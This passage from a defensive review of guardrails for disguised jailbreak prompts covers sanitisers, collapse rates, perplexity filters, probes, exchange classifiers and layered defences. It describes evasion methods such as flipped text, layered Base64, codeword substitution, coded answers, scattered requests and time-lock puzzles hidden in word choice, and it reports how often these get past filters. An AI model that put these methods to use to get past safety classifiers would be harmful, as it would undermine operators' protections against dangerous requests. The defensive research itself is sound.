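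One solution is to accept a reversal only if it improves the text's score. The program must then stop eventually, because every change raises the score and there is a finite number of possible versions. But it can stop too soon. For "sfubx", undoing only the shift gives "retaw" and undoing only the reversal gives "xbufs". Neither is a word, so the program would make no change, although doing both gives "water".

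It is safer to check every flip in a small set at each level of the loop. A program that did this could decode "=IXZ0F2d", which is "water" encoded in Base64 and then reversed. It could handle Base64 and flips in any order, up to the depth the operator allowed. It still could not decode a disguise that was missing from its list.

### A sanitiser frozen before the test

Khan and P measured how much a repair program's results depend on its developers knowing the attacks. Their November 2026 experiment used Laya, an open model that chooses from a list of options and writes no text. For example, it might label a customer review "positive", "neutral" or "negative".

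They edited each of 566 such items in 81 ways. Some edits added a sentence that named the option the attacker wanted, and others changed characters or added filler. An edit with a target option succeeded if Laya chose that option. Any other edit succeeded if Laya wrongly answered an item it had previously got right.

Khan and P then wrote two sanitisers, or clean-up programs. They based one on only four families of attack. It deleted zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, shortened repeated words and removed sentences containing certain phrases. Before testing it on any other family, they recorded a digital fingerprint of its code so they could show they had not changed it later. They wrote the other with the full list of attacks in mind. It applied NFKC, removed many more kinds of invisible character and used a longer list of phrases.

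The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against a version of Laya that Khan and P had trained further.

| Type of attack | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used to build the frozen sanitiser** | | | |
| Added sentences and labels | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and filler | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| **Not used to build it** | | | |
| Added sentences of new kinds | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
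| Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Added sentences with respelled words | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Filler of new kinds | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |
| Changes to the options | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

In the Unicode row, which is the closest to canonicalisation, the frozen sanitiser prevented about a third of the successful attacks and the informed one prevented 96%. The informed sanitiser needed only rules for the right characters.

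Designing the sanitiser with knowledge of the attacks did not always help. The informed sanitiser made no difference against added sentences with respelled words, and attacks using the new filler succeeded more often with it than without it.

Khan and P also calculated the success rate for an attacker who could try 34 of the unfamiliar edits on each item and keep the best. It was 87.0% with no sanitiser, 84.2% with the frozen one and 54.0% with the informed one. The frozen sanitiser therefore gave almost no protection against this attacker, although it had reduced the average success rate of these edits from 23.2% to 18.1%.

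This is only indirect evidence about guardrails and flipped text. Laya does not judge whether prompts are safe, and none of the attack families consisted of reversed letters or words. Khan and P also wrote all the attacks themselves, so even with the frozen sanitiser, they knew which attacks it would face. Attacks written by someone else might have got past it more often.

### The collapse rate

The result with 34 attempts suggests a check that any defender can run. Each distinct version of a prompt that reaches a classifier is another chance for it to make a mistake. If the clean-up turns every version into the same text, the classifier gives them all the same verdict, and trying more versions gains nothing. The collapse rate measures how close the clean-up comes to this:

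collapse rate = 1 − (distinct forms after clean-up ÷ distinct forms before)

Suppose the clean-up applies NFKC, converts capitals to lower case and shortens runs of spaces.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| please water the garden | please water the garden |
| PLEASE Water The GARDEN | please water the garden |
| please[three spaces]water the garden | please water the garden |
| ｐｌｅａｓｅ water the garden | please water the garden |
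| plaese wtaer the gadren | plaese wtaer the gadren |
| nedrag eht retaw esaelp | nedrag eht retaw esaelp |

Six forms become three, so the collapse rate is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. If each form had also contained a different misspelling, all six would have stayed distinct and the rate would have been 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0% rate for this kind of Unicode, case and space clean-up on randomly altered prompts.

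The same clean-up also scores 0% on a sentence and its three flipped versions. A program that always picked the readable version would reduce the four forms to one and score 75%, the maximum for four forms.

The test needs only harmless prompts and a program that disguises them, not a classifier. Ideally, someone who did not build the clean-up would choose the disguises. As with any canonicaliser, the defender should also check that prompts with different meanings stay distinct after the clean-up.

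Clean-up can be useful even when the collapse rate is low. Shill and Nandi's detectors regained most of their accuracy on documents with homoglyphs, although the clean-up left most of those documents imperfect. The collapse rate counts a text with one wrong letter as a complete miss, but that letter may hardly affect a classifier.

### What the chat model can still read

Defenders have an advantage too, because a disguise is useless if the chat model cannot read it. This rules out many letter swaps. Bafna and colleagues swapped the letters of ten languages to create "new" ones, then gave GPT-5.1 word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar. The materials helped, but the model still translated the new languages far worse than the ordinary ones. With all the materials, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible mark. The models they tested also could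 not undo the letter swaps when given step-by-step instructions.

This limit weakens as models improve. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on Caesar ciphers. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary texts exactly right, and three open models got none. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini on standard encodings. Each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits or letters. The two tests used different encodings, so they don't measure progress directly, but common encodings are clearly no longer much of an obstacle.

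Adding layers makes a disguise harder to decode for the chat model as well as the guardrail. If a model decodes each layer correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it decodes all three layers of a three-layer disguise 73% of the time. At 99% per layer, the figure is 97%. Extra layers therefore hinder attacks on weaker chat models much more than attacks on strong ones.

A guardrail that could decode text as well as the chat model would not need a list of decoders. When a prompt explains its disguise, such a guardrail could apply the explanation instead of searching through thousands of views. Small guardrails often lack this ability. Zhang and colleagues tested the general-purpose models from which Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were built on 19 encodings. One model could not decode 12 of the encodings at all, and the other could not decode 14. Twelve of the 19 were ciphers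 or codes that rewrite letters or bytes, and neither guardrail flagged more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any of those.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that a guardrail much faster than the chat model it protects cannot catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their proof on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to open. If a puzzle takes ten seconds to open and the guardrail has to answer in a tenth of a second, a chat model with ten seconds to spare can read the message but the guardrail cannot. In the proof, they hide the puzzle in the word choice of a normal-looking prompt, so the guardrail can't just reject text that it fails to decode.

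Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, such as canonicalisers. This extension assumes that a signal hidden in the text can survive the kinds of edits the filter makes.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the proof shows that such chat models can exist, but not that current ones behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee covering every possible chat model, but it doesn't establish how often a guardrail would fail in practice.

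The result about faster filters would not apply to a guardrail with as much computing time as the chat model. Ball and colleagues object that an operator who had such a guardrail could use it in place of the chat model, and would also have to make sure the guardrail was safe. Cost is a more immediate problem, since every prompt would need two large models. An operator could save money by sending the large guardrail only those prompts that contain a reading rule or that the decoder cannot turn into ordinary text. If the large guardrail cost 20 times as much to run as the small one and handled 2% of prompts, the cost of screening would rise by 40%. But the small guardrail would still have to detect that a prompt like the one about apples and pears should go to the large one.

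## What can catch a disguised request that decoding misses?

When decoding fails, a guardrail can still flag a prompt for looking strange, or check the chat model's answer instead. Developers can also train the classifier on disguised prompts so it depends less on a decoder.

### Flagging strange text

Perplexity can raise an alarm as well as help choose between word orders. Filters usually calculate the same measure from logarithms:

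PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)])

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Flipped text has high perplexity because its fragments rarely follow one another. For example, a model gives "rag" a low probability after "ned".

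In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas tested the idea on 1,407 prompts with garbled, machine-generated endings designed to stop a chat model from refusing. Nearly 90% of these prompts scored above 1,000 when measured with the language model GPT-2. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Short phrases were especially likely to score high if they contained code, formulas, misspellings or words from other languages. A threshold of 1,000 can also flag a typing error but miss a reversal of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 scores of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

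Alon and Kamfonas reduced the errors by also using the prompt's length, since the garbled prompts were long and many of the high-scoring harmless ones were very short. Their classifier caught 355 of 359 garbled prompts in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Because it uses length, the classifier might also miss a short flipped prompt, which would resemble a short harmless phrase.

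Ordinary text around a flipped passage lowers the average perplexity. In an invented example, 12 flipped tokens have a perplexity of 3,000 and the surrounding text has a perplexity of 30.

| Ordinary tokens around the flipped passage | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 300 |
| 48 | 75 |
| 108 | 48 |

A strict threshold could still catch some of these prompts, but it would block more harmless ones. Yang and colleagues compared DecipherGuard with a perplexity filter whose threshold was 106. They chose the threshold by a method meant to hold false positives to a set limit, such as 1%. The filter caught 28.67% of the jailbreak prompts. Its combined score of 45.83% implies a false-positive rate of

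1 − 0.4583² ÷ 0.2867 = 27%,

so a threshold that suits one collection of harmless prompts may fail badly on another. Liu, He and colleagues, who published *FlipAttack*, also found their perplexity filter ineffective against flipped prompts.

Scoring short stretches of text prevents the dilution. According to Alon and Kamfonas, a windowed filter built by Jain and colleagues in 2023 blocked 80% of attacks designed to keep perplexity low, but it also rejected about 7% of harmless prompts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a finer version that looks for suspicious tokens one by one.

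Characters per token is a measure of strangeness that takes less compute and doesn't depend on a list of disguises. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their thresholds for reversed text also separated Caesar ciphers from ordinary English with at least 99.4% accuracy. The measure would presumably also flag many of the letter swaps that are too numerous for a decoder to try.

Measuring how unusual a text is will not catch the prompt in which "apple" means "water", because that prompt is fluent English. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on fluent jailbreaks that were circulating publicly. One of the six, a perplexity filter, detected nothing in 3,000 test records.

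Spam filters also treated disguised words as evidence of spam, and legitimate email rarely contains them. But chatbot users often send code and text in many languages, so a strange prompt should get a closer check, not an automatic refusal.

### Training on disguised prompts

Developers can train a classifier on labelled prompts and disguised copies that keep the same labels. "Water the garden" and "retaw eht nedrag" would both go into the training data as safe. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until it tends to classify both forms the same way. Developers need to disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, or the classifier may learn that anything odd is unsafe.

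This training can be cheap. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, a developer can leave it as it is and train two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W(new) = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536. Yang and colleagues trained DecipherGuard's classifier this way on 940 prompts, which took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. They tested it on the same kinds of jailbreak they had used in training, so its gains are not evidence that it can catch new disguises.

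The limited evidence on new disguises is discouraging. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a comparison of guardrails, reports that some cannot handle unfamiliar attacks because their developers used too narrow a range of jailbreaks. The early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro also did badly on text typed with the wrong keyboard setting, despite training on a close variant. A classifier that has learned common reversed words might similarly fail on rare ones, or on a different flip.

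*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested a related method that needs no retraining. The method represents the meaning of known English jailbreaks as lists of numbers and compares each new prompt with them, even if the prompt is in another language. On collections made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates, it caught 78% to 92% of unsafe prompts with at most 1% false positives. It did much worse on less familiar material, and storing more examples increased both the share of unsafe prompts it caught and the false positives. Collaborative spam filters had the same limitation, since they could only match messages similar to ones people had already reported.

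### Reading the answer

A harmful answer usually has to be readable to be useful. If the chat model replies to a flipped prompt in plain English, a guardrail can classify the reply without decoding the prompt. Spam had a similar weakness, because a disguised advertisement still needed a working link or telephone number.

But a user can ask the chat model to disguise its answer too. Suppose the user who replaced "water" with "apple" and "garden" with "pear" asks the model to give its advice in the same code. The reply "Apple the pear at dusk" means little by itself, but it makes sense when read with the prompt that defines the words.

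Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that people could get past it by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the chat model answer in coded language. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. It can then catch a scattered request that it missed in the prompt, because the chat model often puts the pieces together in its answer. A user may still receive the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

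The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one screened everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic. It cost about a third as much to run as the better one, so the total was

1/3 + 10% = 43%

of the cost of running the better classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

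In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula that uses the chat model's own internal activity:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

The list a contains the numbers the chat model has already calculated while processing a token. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations.

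The system averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token does not stop an answer. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining them worked better than using either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes.

To test each system, people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives computation relative to the old system.

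| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. But together the newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the old rate would have produced about 19. The comparison is inexact because the systems protected different chat models and the rules for rewarding testers changed.

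In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attack on the final system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme found such attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system's refusal rate is far below the published rate for Anthropic's first classifiers, but little of that drop seems to come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and fewer than 1% of those exchanges were refused. A first stage can therefore flag many harmless exchanges without blocking many users.

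A probe might be especially useful against flipped text. If the chat model decodes "nedrag" as "garden", its internal activity may reflect that meaning, and the probe could use it without a separate decoder. This is an inference, because the published totals do not separate flipped text from other disguises. Reversed word order weakened a similar internal signal in an experiment by Arazzi and colleagues, which is a reason for caution.

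### Combining guards before and after the chat model

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defences. Some of these defences block prompts, some add text to the prompt, such as a reminder to answer responsibly, and others check the answer. They first ran 19 attacks on undefended chat models and chose five to represent the rest, then tested the defences against those five on two older chat models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

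Each attack had between 5 and 80 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, depending on its type, and one success was enough. For each attack, Luo and Han calculated

reduction = (success rate without defence − success rate with defence) ÷ success rate without defence

and averaged the results. They measured the effect on ordinary use by having an LLM compare answers to harmless instructions with those of a reference model. Wrongly refusing an instruction would count against a defence here.

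| Defences | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% | not given |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the prompt | 82.3% | −7.0% | 0.23 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the answer | 83.7% | −7.4% | 0.13 seconds |
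| The previous two rows combined | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| The same prompt guards, a safety reminder and three answer guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

The perplexity filter's 19.2% came entirely from its effect on one attack, which adds a garbled ending to the request. The filter cut that attack's success from 93% to 1% on Vicuna and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5, but did not reduce the success of the other four. It lowered answer quality nearly as much as far more effective defences did.

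Prompt guards and answer guards seem to miss some of the same attacks. The prompt guards in the fifth row left 17.7% of the original attack success, and the answer guards left 16.3%. If their misses were independent, combining them would leave about 2.9% (0.177 × 0.163), but the combination left 5.4%. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over different attacks.

The overlap was clearest with an attack that hides a request inside a longer task. With only the prompt guards, the attack succeeded for 19 of the 100 requests on Vicuna and 21 on GPT-3.5. Adding the two answer guards changed these numbers only to 20 and 16. A safety reminder barely helped by itself, leaving 96 and 98 successes, but adding it to the four guards reduced the numbers to 9 and 6. The effect of combining defences is therefore hard to predict from testing them separately.

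The original 19 attacks included flipping, but the five used to test defences did not. The table therefore shows how layers can work together, but not how well they stop flipped text.

Luo and Han also tested three recommended combinations (the second, fifth and sixth rows of the table) on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests. The combinations reduced attack success by 84.8% to 100%. On 250 harmless prompts close to the boundary of what a chatbot should refuse, the two larger combinations wrongly refused 7.2% to 8.0%, and the pair of prompt guards refused 1.2%. Without the defences, the chat models refused none. Wrongful refusals would probably be much rarer on everyday traffic, but 250 prompts are far too few to check for a rate near 0.05%.

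### An order for the layers

The arrangement below is inferred from the separate tests, since nobody appears to have tested all of it together on flipped text. Checks that take little compute run first, and the strangeness score can trigger a closer check but not a refusal.

| Layer | Job | What to measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up and decoding | Make readable copies of the prompt for the guardrail | Collapse rate, and the share of harmless prompts it damages | Tests on look-alike characters, Base64 and Caesar ciphers; inference for flips |
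| Strangeness score | Send odd passages to the larger classifier | Share of unlisted disguises it flags, and share of harmless code, short prompts and other languages | Tests on reversed English letters; inference as a way to route prompts |
| Small prompt classifier | Check the original and the best decoded view; refuse clear cases and pass on doubtful ones | Recall and false positives on disguised prompts, including a disguise left out of training | Tests on plain text and other disguises; inference for decoded flips |
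| Probe | Monitor the answer as the chat model writes it | Share of harmful answers it passes to the larger classifier, and share of all traffic | Anthropic's tests on weapons questions; inference for flips |
| Larger exchange classifier | Make the final decision from the prompt and the answer | Refusals on real traffic, successful attacks, delay and cost | Anthropic's tests on weapons questions; inference for flips |

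The operator needs one limit on false positives for the whole system. Suppose the early layers send 4% of harmless prompts to the larger classifier, which wrongly refuses 1% of those, or 0.04% of all harmless prompts. If the total limit is 0.05%, the small classifier can wrongly refuse only another 0.01% by itself.

The operator also has to measure recall on the whole system. If the prompt classifier and the answer classifier each catch 90% of harmful requests, together they could miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The operator can measure this overlap by testing the answer classifier on the requests that the prompt classifier missed.
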